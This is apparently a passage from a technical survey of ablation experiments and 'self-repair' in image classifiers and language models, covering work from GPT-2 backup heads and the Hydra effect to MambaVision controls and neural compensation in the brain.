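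Removing a block changes the running sum, and some points in a network may be sensitive to any change of that size. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested for this in three sizes of MambaVision (T, S and B), using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. MambaVision combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the patches in sequence while updating an internal state.

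In each block, they replaced the output *x* of the attention or Mamba part with its mean *x̄* over 256 images and left the residual connection and the MLP unchanged. This adds a disturbance Δ = *x̄* − *x* to the running sum. The *size-matched control* keeps *x* and adds the same disturbance with its channels shuffled. For example, (3, 0, −4) might become (−4, 3, 0). Both have a length of 5, but the shuffled one no longer corresponds to what the block computed. They averaged the results over ten shuffles.

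They ran the same test on two networks without Mamba blocks. DeiT-Small is a standard vision transformer, while Swin-T lowers its resolution in stages, as MambaVision does. All figures are percentage points of accuracy:

| Network | Average drop from removing one block | Largest excess of removal over control | Largest excess of control over removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
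| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 4.2 | 8.7 |

In MambaVision, removing a block did about as much damage as its control, a meaningless disturbance of the same size at the same place. The most damaging single removal in MambaVision-T caused a drop of 1.13 points, and its controls caused an average drop of 1.29. In an ordinary ablation study, without these controls, this block would have looked like the most important one in the network.

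The test can detect a difference where there is one. Removing the second attention layer of DeiT-Small caused a 9.7-point drop, compared with 5.4 for its controls. But the largest gap in that network was in the opposite direction. Removing the first layer caused a 1.4-point drop, compared with 10.1 for its controls. Shuffling can put large changes into channels that normally vary little, which may do more damage than losing the layer's information. As a check, Kousar and Zia used another control that keeps each change in its own channel and randomly flips signs. In MambaVision-T, it gave nearly the same results as shuffling.

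MambaVision's differences are also small partly because removing its blocks does little damage. When the damage is only 0.1 points, there is little room for a difference. Kousar and Zia therefore divided the typical difference between removal and control by the typical damage. The ratio was 0.20 to 0.42 for the three MambaVision models, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. By this measure, MambaVision is similar to Swin-T, and DeiT-Small is the outlier.

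Removing a block takes its output away, while the control keeps the output and adds noise to it, so the two could each lower accuracy by a point for different reasons. But because the control does equal damage, the size of the drop isn't evidence of what the block computes. The result also depends on the images. When Kousar and Zia used noisy ones, removing MambaVision-T's first Mamba block lowered accuracy by 4.1 points more than its control did.

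### Removing all blocks of one type

Groups of blocks gave a very different result. Kousar and Zia removed all the Mamba blocks or all the attention blocks of a model at once. For the controls in this table, they shuffled all the blocks in a stage in the same way, so that disturbances which pointed in similar directions still did so and could add up:

| Model and blocks removed | Sum of single drops (points) | Drop when removed together | Ratio | Drop under the control |
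|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, 6 Mamba | 1.06 | 3.90 | 3.7 | 1.80 |
| T, 6 attention | 2.96 | 20.58 | 7.0 | 7.81 |
| S, 7 Mamba | 0.78 | 3.14 | 4.0 | 1.54 |
| S, 5 attention | 1.79 | 9.32 | 5.2 | 3.82 |
| B, 8 Mamba | 0.51 | 2.42 | 4.8 | 0.40 |
| B, 7 attention | 1.08 | 9.10 | 8.4 | 1.10 |

The controls' combined damage also exceeded the sum of their individual effects, but only by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5. The blocks' computations therefore matter far more as a group than they appeared to individually. The table can't show whether attention matters more than Mamba, because the Mamba blocks always come first within each stage, so the effect of block type can't be separated from the effect of depth.

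The results for pairs of blocks are less clear. In MambaVision-T, removing both blocks together did significantly more damage than removing them separately for 9 of the 66 possible pairs, and both blocks in each of those pairs were of the same type. But for three of the four strongest pairs, the controls produced nearly the same excess damage.

Kousar and Zia call the greater-than-additive damage from removing a group "compensation" and liken it to self-repair in language models, but it doesn't require any block to respond to a loss. Duplicate units show the same positive interaction, and so do units that add different evidence to the same score, like the bed and lamp units. In both cases, the remaining units keep doing what they did before.

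The controls don't rule out this explanation. Shuffled disturbances don't consistently lower the correct class's score, so they should add up to less damage than losing real evidence for that class. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, similarly uses "compensated" for cases where removing a group of attention heads changes an answer but removing any one of them doesn't.

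Besides accuracy, Kousar and Zia measured how far the running sum had moved after the last block. In MambaVision-T, the relative distance was 0.37 after removing the Mamba blocks and 0.47 after removing the attention blocks, compared with 0.25 and 0.29 under the shuffled controls. So the network amplified the loss of real content more than a shuffled disturbance. It showed no sign of repairing the damage when a group of blocks was removed, but this leaves open whether later blocks make up for a single missing one. One could test that by removing a single block and recording what each later block adds.

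### Neurons in CLIP

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) comes closest to providing evidence of self-repair in an image network. CLIP learns to match pictures with text, and can classify a picture by finding the class whose description, such as "A photo of a dog", matches it best. Gandelsman and colleagues studied the MLP neurons in its image encoder, a 12-layer vision transformer.

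These neurons contribute almost nothing directly to the output. Most of their influence goes through later layers, so the researchers calculated a *second-order effect*, the part that travels through later attention layers and from there straight to the output. The calculation holds the attention patterns fixed and leaves out any change in later neurons. They then compared two ways of ablating all the neurons in layer 9:

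- Replacing only their second-order effects with the mean left an accuracy of 29.6 percent on ImageNet.
- Replacing their activations with the mean, and letting every later layer respond as usual, left 52.3 percent.

Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the smaller loss in the ordinary ablation to self-repair, which is plausible. The 22.7-point difference has to come from effects that the second-order calculation leaves out, including changes in later attention patterns and later neurons, and together these effects raised accuracy. But the researchers did not record how any later component changed, so we can't tell from the result what responded or whether it restored the lost information. They also say they did not analyze interactions between neurons in different layers.

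Elsewhere they say that ablating a single neuron reveals little because many neurons encode the same concept. Averaging accuracy over all pictures probably contributes too. Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for less than 2 percent of pictures, so even a large effect on those pictures would barely change overall accuracy.

In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) ablated attention heads in a larger CLIP model. They expected the most damage from removing heads whose contribution, when turned back into a picture, resembled the original. Removing some of these heads did little damage, which they suggest "likely reflects the Hydra effect", a name for self-repair in language models. They didn't test this, and redundancy would explain the result equally well.

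A limited search, mostly of work on vision transformers, found no study that removes a component from an image network and records how each later layer's contribution changes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this measurement for a language model.

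## Self-repair in transformers and its relation to the image studies

In a transformer, researchers can measure what each component contributes to the output before and after they remove another component. As in a ResNet, every layer adds its output to a running sum, and the model computes its scores, or *logits*, from that sum. A language model has one logit for each possible next word. Apart from a final normalization step, each logit is a weighted sum, so researchers can split it into one contribution per component.

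### Direct, total and compensatory effects

Suppose a component adds 10 to the score of the correct answer. The *direct effect* of removing it is the change in the score when all other components keep their original outputs, here −10. The *total effect* is the change when every later component may respond. If the score falls by only 3, the later components must together add 7 more than they did before. That 7 is the *compensatory effect*:

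$$\underbrace{-3}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-10}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{7}_{\text{compensatory}}$$

In a redundant network, the later components don't change at all. Here are two networks that start out the same:

| | Removed component | Later components | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair, before removal | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Self-repair, after removal | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Redundancy, before removal | 10 | 10 | 20 |
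| Redundancy, after removal | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the best wrong answer scores 8, both networks still answer correctly and have the same accuracy, but their scores differ. In the redundant network, the total effect equals the direct effect, −10, and the compensatory effect is zero.

A third possibility is *erasure*, which *The Hydra Effect* describes alongside self-repair as a simple way for the total effect to be zero. Suppose one component adds 10 and a later component always subtracts whatever the first one adds. Removing the first component then leaves the output unchanged, because the later component was already cancelling its contribution. The later component's contribution rises from −10 to 0, so the compensatory effect is 10, although the network has not recovered anything it was using.

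### Backup heads in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right person's name. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They scored the model by subtracting the other name's logit from the correct name's logit. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3 percent of the time.

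GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers with 12 *heads* each. A head copies information from some earlier words to the current position. To find the heads that affect the answer most directly, the researchers ran the model on one sentence but replaced part of the computation with activations from a sentence containing three unrelated names. They replaced only what reached the output without passing through another head. This lets the MLPs respond, so the measured effect is slightly broader than the direct effect defined above. Three *name mover heads* raised the score most. They attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. Two *negative name mover heads* lower the score of the name they attend to.

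When the researchers ablated the name movers, other heads began to copy the name. These *backup name mover heads* do not normally move the correct name to the output. The researchers replaced the name movers' activations with means over sentences that had the same structure but unrelated names, which removed the name's identity but kept the information that a name belonged there. This makes it less likely that the backups were merely reacting to an unnatural input.

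Self-repair complicates mapping a network by ablation, because how important a component looks depends on which others have already been removed. A backup head looks unimportant when it is removed from the intact model, but important when the name mover heads have been removed first.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested for similar behavior in a larger model and across many facts. They gave a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they recorded what every layer contributed to the logit of the model's most likely next word. Then they replaced one layer's output with its output on another prompt and recorded all the contributions again, using 15 such replacements to average out the noise.

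In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to compensate by contributing much more than before, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs also compensated, because they normally lower the score of the preferred word and lowered it less after the ablation.

To measure how regular the response was, the researchers compared the direct effect with the compensatory effect across all prompts. The relationship was strongest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92 percent of the variance. That figure describes how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss it restored. If later layers always restored exactly a fifth of the loss, compensation would be perfectly predictable but most of the damage would remain. Compensation restored about 70 percent of the loss at the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, so a loss of 10 became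 about 3, as in the worked example.

The "Hydra effect" is named after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, a description that fits some layers better than others. By layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLPs subtracting less, with little growth in any attention layer. Early layers had almost no direct effect on the output, but ablating them did a lot of damage because so much later computation depends on them.

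Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout causes backup heads. The 7-billion-parameter model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it could still strengthen it in models that use it. McGrath and colleagues guess that training may sometimes break a component by accident, which would favor networks that can work without it, but they did not test this.

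### Single heads and the normalization step

Removing a whole layer is a large change, and both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, they used 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from its training data. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

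Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

Part of this repair did not require any later head or MLP to change. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running sum by a factor *S* that is proportional to the sum's length. Removing a head often shortens the sum, so the factor falls to a smaller value *S′* and everything that remains counts for more. If Δ_direct is the change in the head's direct effect, then

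$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{direct}}$$

Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2 percent change in normalization offsets more than half the loss because it applies to the whole logit, not only to the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 percent of self-repair to this step.

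The choice of replacement value matters here too. The researchers examined one head of a smaller Pythia model on the tokens where it contributed most. The normalization factor fell on 91 percent of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with activations from other text, on 99 percent when they used the mean, and on all of them when they used zero. Some of the repair that follows a zero ablation is therefore caused by using zero as the replacement value.

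Another part of the repair came from MLP neurons that normally cancel what earlier components wrote. After the ablation, these neurons cancel less of it, which the researchers call *anti-erasure*. Only a few neurons did most of this on any one prompt, and they varied from prompt to prompt. Given all this variation, the researchers thought it unlikely that self-repair has a single clear explanation.

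They did find some preliminary evidence for a more general explanation, the iterative refinement that Greff and colleagues proposed for image ResNets. Iterative refinement would produce self-repair without a dedicated backup mechanism.

### Whether later components are recruited or released

In the worked example, the later components "add 7 more" after the removal, which could happen in two ways. A component that contributed nothing before might begin to add 7, or a component that had been subtracting 7 might stop because the signal it was offsetting is gone. The direct effect is −10, the total effect is −3 and the compensatory effect is 7 in both cases, so we can't tell from these values which one happened.

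Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is of the second kind. In their view, no components are recruited after an ablation, and the opposing components, which they call *counterweights*, keep working as before but have less to oppose.

They tested this in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had to judge whether a statement was true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the activation of these core neurons by degrees instead of just removing them. If a core neuron has activation *a* on a statement and *a′* on its partner, the setting at *dose* λ is

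$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation, at −1 it has its activation on the partner statement, and at 0 it is halfway between the two. Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses, but the data determine which ones. Suppose the neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which is beyond the value for the false statement. The ablation then removes the signal for "true" and also adds a strong signal for "false", a harm that Li and Janson call spoofing.

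For each later unit *r*, the researchers measured how much it contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. Their claim is that the contribution follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

As the core signal is withdrawn, a counterweight contributes more to the correct verdict (its slope γ is negative), while a *relay* contributes less (its slope is positive). The researchers tested 81 later directions and found 68 with a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted each line using doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines predicted these contributions to within 9 percent of a typical direction's range.

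The straight line is evidence against a switch, because a backup that stayed at its resting level until the core signal was nearly gone would produce a bend. The slopes also had some basis in the trained weights, since directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core neuron's output tended to respond more strongly. In GPT-2 small, where this line of research began, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

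But a straight-line response doesn't show that a component was opposing anything in the intact network. Take the small cat-and-dog classifier from earlier, in which unit B computes ReLU(*x* − A). For a cat, *x* is 1, so as A falls from 1 to 0, B rises from 0 to 1 in a straight line. B follows a fixed rule with a constant slope, as the theory requires, but it outputs 0 while A is intact and so looks as if it has switched on when A is removed. Every response to an ablation follows some fixed rule, because ablation never changes the network's remaining weights. The experiment's new finding is that these responses are gradual and roughly proportional to the change. Calling a response a release also requires knowing that the component's contribution was negative before the ablation. This was true of many of the 2026 counterweights, while others were close to inert.

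The evidence is also narrow, because Ahmad and colleagues studied one task in the four larger models and picked their 81 directions for their visible link to words about truth or falsehood. The law holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and the response levels off beyond full inversion. They attribute at most 4.5 percent of the response to normalization, well below the earlier estimate of 30 percent, but the two figures come from different interventions. Giving a neuron its value from a partner statement does not necessarily shorten the running sum the way an ablation often does.

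### Splitting the repair into parts

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, put numbers on release and backup. They used the same name-completion task and ablated *retrieval heads*, which copy the correct name. A separate group, the *copy-suppression heads*, lowers the score of a name the model already favors. The researchers divided the repair into three terms:

- *Release*: the copy-suppression heads subtract less.
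- *Backup*: the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs.
- *Normalization*: the effect of the final rescaling.

In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Release accounted for 0.32 of this and backup for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalization. When twenty or more heads were ablated, backup was at least twice as large as release.

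This split doesn't rule out the idea that all repair is release, because the backup term includes every component outside the two chosen groups, even an MLP neuron that subtracts less. The known copy-suppression heads account for about a third of the repair in this case, but the split doesn't measure how much of the rest comes from components that previously opposed the answer.

The same study compared models of different sizes from the Pythia family, which trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers matched the damage so that each model lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution:

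| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in the intact model (logits) | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Direct contribution lost | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Change in the final score | +0.05 | −0.38 |

The small model more than made up for the loss, while the large one recovered about a quarter of it. The large model had less suppression to release, and its backup response was also weaker. This makes any single figure for how much transformers repair themselves hard to defend. The result is compatible with the 70 percent that McGrath and colleagues found in a 7-billion-parameter model, since they removed whole layers, used a different task and studied a different family of models.

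*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a method for finding backups that are inactive in the intact model. The method first removes a primary set of components, then ranks the rest by how much more damage their removal does now than in the intact model. On the name-completion task, it recovered the known backup heads. This increase in damage is the interaction defined earlier for pairs of units. Plain duplicates could also produce a large value, so the study checks separately whether the components it finds take part in the repair.

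### Opposition between neighboring layers

If later components oppose earlier ones all the time, the opposition should be visible without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for it by measuring the cosine similarity between what neighboring layers add to the running sum. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Over about 100,000 tokens, the average between neighboring layers was about −0.2 in five of the seven model families. Layers further apart did not systematically oppose each other. The effect is strong compared with chance, since the cosine similarity of two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions is rarely more than 0.03 from zero, though real layer outputs are not random vectors.

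The researchers then scaled one layer's contribution up or down and measured how the next layer responded. The similarity changed almost linearly with the scaling, and the next layer opposed the contribution more when it was doubled and less when it was shrunk. This fits the explanation that the next layer always responds this way better than the explanation that it does so only after damage.

When they removed the contribution entirely, however, the similarity often became positive, meaning that the next layer now wrote some of what the missing layer would have written. If the next layer had only stopped opposing the missing layer, the similarity would have risen only to zero. So these layers seem both to stop opposing the missing layer and to replace some of its output, and the response can be linear throughout. Patrawala and colleagues caution that such extreme settings put a model in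 states that never occur in normal use, and that the positive values may come from a separate mechanism.

The two families without this pattern were Microsoft's Phi and GPT-2, the family in which researchers first found backup heads. Opposition between neighboring layers therefore can't be the general cause of self-repair, although individual heads in GPT-2 do oppose each other. The researchers suggest that dropout in these designs may explain the pattern's absence, although the original proposal was that dropout creates backups.

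They also mention earlier work that found positive similarity between layers in vision transformers. If that is typical, repair in image models is less likely to come from neighboring layers that stop opposing one another. It might be more like the refinement Greff and colleagues described, in which successive blocks push in a similar direction.

### Self-repair in models of tables

The transformers in *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) are closer to image classifiers in that they choose between classes. Their input is a table of labeled examples, such as patient records, together with new rows to classify. The researchers skipped one layer at a time in six such models and averaged the results over 49 small datasets.

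Skipping an early layer usually reduced accuracy the most, while skipping a middle or late layer often had little effect. The researchers could not tell from the final accuracy whether the small effect was due to redundancy or self-repair. So they trained a separate decoder for each layer to turn its activations into a prediction, and used these decoders to track the quality of the prediction through the rest of the network. When they skipped a middle or late layer, the prediction got worse and then recovered over the following layers, but it generally did not recover when they skipped the first layer.

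This goes further than measuring the final output, but it doesn't fully separate the two explanations. The researchers scored predictions by how well the model ranked the two classes, on a scale with a maximum of 1. If the intact model is already near 1 halfway through its layers, it has little room to improve, so a damaged model can catch up even if its later layers add only the evidence they always add. To rule this out, the researchers would have to compare each later layer's contribution with and without the skipped layer, as *The Hydra Effect* does.

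Another experiment does support the idea that layers have overlapping functions. The researchers trained a small model with a single layer that ran up to six times in a row, and it performed almost as well as a model with six different layers. If one layer can do every step, the steps in an ordinary model may be similar enough for one to compensate for the loss of another.

### What the image studies anticipated

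The two literatures refer to each other only briefly. *The Hydra Effect* cites Morcos and colleagues near the beginning for the natural expectation that ablating important components will substantially degrade performance. Near the end, it cites the same 2018 paper as an example of earlier ablation work, and warns that measuring the total effect is not enough without also examining how later parts of the network change. It adds that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation. It also borrows from Veit and colleagues' work on ResNets the idea of writing a network as a sum over paths.

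The first citation is a little surprising, since the 2018 paper is best known for removals that did less harm than people expected. But Morcos and colleagues defined a unit's importance as the damage from removing it, so by their definition an important unit can't have a small total effect. In a network that repairs itself, removing a unit can do little damage even if the unit contributes a great deal in ordinary use.

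The image studies reported much of what later puzzled transformer researchers. Removing a single unit usually had a small total effect, and several groups warned that a unit may look dispensable because others carry the same information. Liu and colleagues described duplicate units in 2018, four years before the work on backup heads.

Morcos and colleagues' argument that dropout encourages spare copies is the closest to the later debate, since Wang and colleagues gave a similar reason for backup heads. In the 2018 argument, the copies are already active before anything is ablated, so the network would be redundant. Backup heads, however, do much of their copying only after the name movers are ablated. The 2018 argument therefore gives a reason to expect spare copies, but not a change in what they do after ablation.

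The image studies recorded loss, accuracy or the rank of the correct class, but did not compare the activations of later units before and after a removal. Even Kousar and Zia, who liken their MambaVision results to the Hydra effect, did not record how each later block responded.

Self-repair therefore remains a possible explanation for the small effects, alongside redundancy and averaging over classes. When a removal does serious harm, as it did for the waterfall unit, later layers can't have fully compensated, though they may have compensated in part.

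### Why plain convolutional networks are harder to analyze

Although the later activations would have been easy to record, it would not have been easy to split the score into direct and compensatory effects, because a plain convolutional network has no running sum connecting every layer directly to the output. A unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer can affect the class scores only through the fully connected layers that follow. Ablating it while holding all later units at their original activations therefore leaves the scores unchanged. Its direct effect, as defined above, is zero, even if the network can't recognize any bedrooms without it.

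In a plain network, only units in the last hidden layer affect the class scores directly, because each score is a weighted sum of their activations. No later hidden units can compensate when one of these units is removed. Units in earlier layers have later hidden units that could compensate for their loss, but they affect the class scores only through those later units.

One cannot generally divide a later unit's activation among the units that feed it. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(A + B − 1), and A and B are both 1. Its activation is 1, and removing either A or B lowers it to 0. The two losses add up to 2, which is more than the original activation. A residual network avoids much of this difficulty because its blocks add to a common sum, as long as no ReLU acts on the sum itself.

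Self-repair can also be tested in a plain network by removing a unit in two separate runs. In the first run, all the other units can respond. In the second, a few suspected backups are held at their original activations. If the score is lower in the second run, the backups' response was helping. Gupta and colleagues use this kind of control on attention heads. In the classifier where B computes ReLU(*x* − A), removing A and holding B at its original 0 makes the network miss every cat, while letting B respond makes it detect them all. In the classifier with duplicate units, B is 1 before and after the removal, so holding it there makes no difference. The test only works if some later units remain free, because holding a whole layer of a plain network at its original activations restores the original output, regardless of any changes before that layer.

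### Compensation for lost neurons

David Barrett, who wrote the 2018 paper with Ari Morcos and others, had already studied how the brain compensates for lost neurons. *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* (Barrett, Denève and Machens, 2016) starts from the observation that diseases can kill neurons for years before anyone notices, and that silencing neurons in an experiment often has no visible effect on behavior.

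The 2016 paper proposes that when neurons are lost, the remaining ones immediately change how they fire, which preserves the circuit's function as far as possible. In the model, this compensation requires no learning and no change in the connections between neurons. It depends on a tight balance between excitation and inhibition, and it fails at a *recovery boundary*, the point where the loss of neurons upsets that balance. The researchers use the model to explain why neurons in the visual cortex and elsewhere change what they respond to after an experimenter silences others.

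This is self-repair in the sense used here, described seven years before *The Hydra Effect*. It also resembles the 2026 account of counterweights, because the response comes from fixed connections that were already active before the damage. But neurons in such a circuit keep influencing one another, so those alongside a silenced neuron can respond, whereas in a feedforward image classifier only later layers can.

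Morcos and colleagues cite the 2016 paper in support of their finding that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance. They mention it among studies of the benefits of neural systems that tolerate noise in individual neurons. They don't raise the possibility that other units in their own networks changed their activity when one unit was removed.
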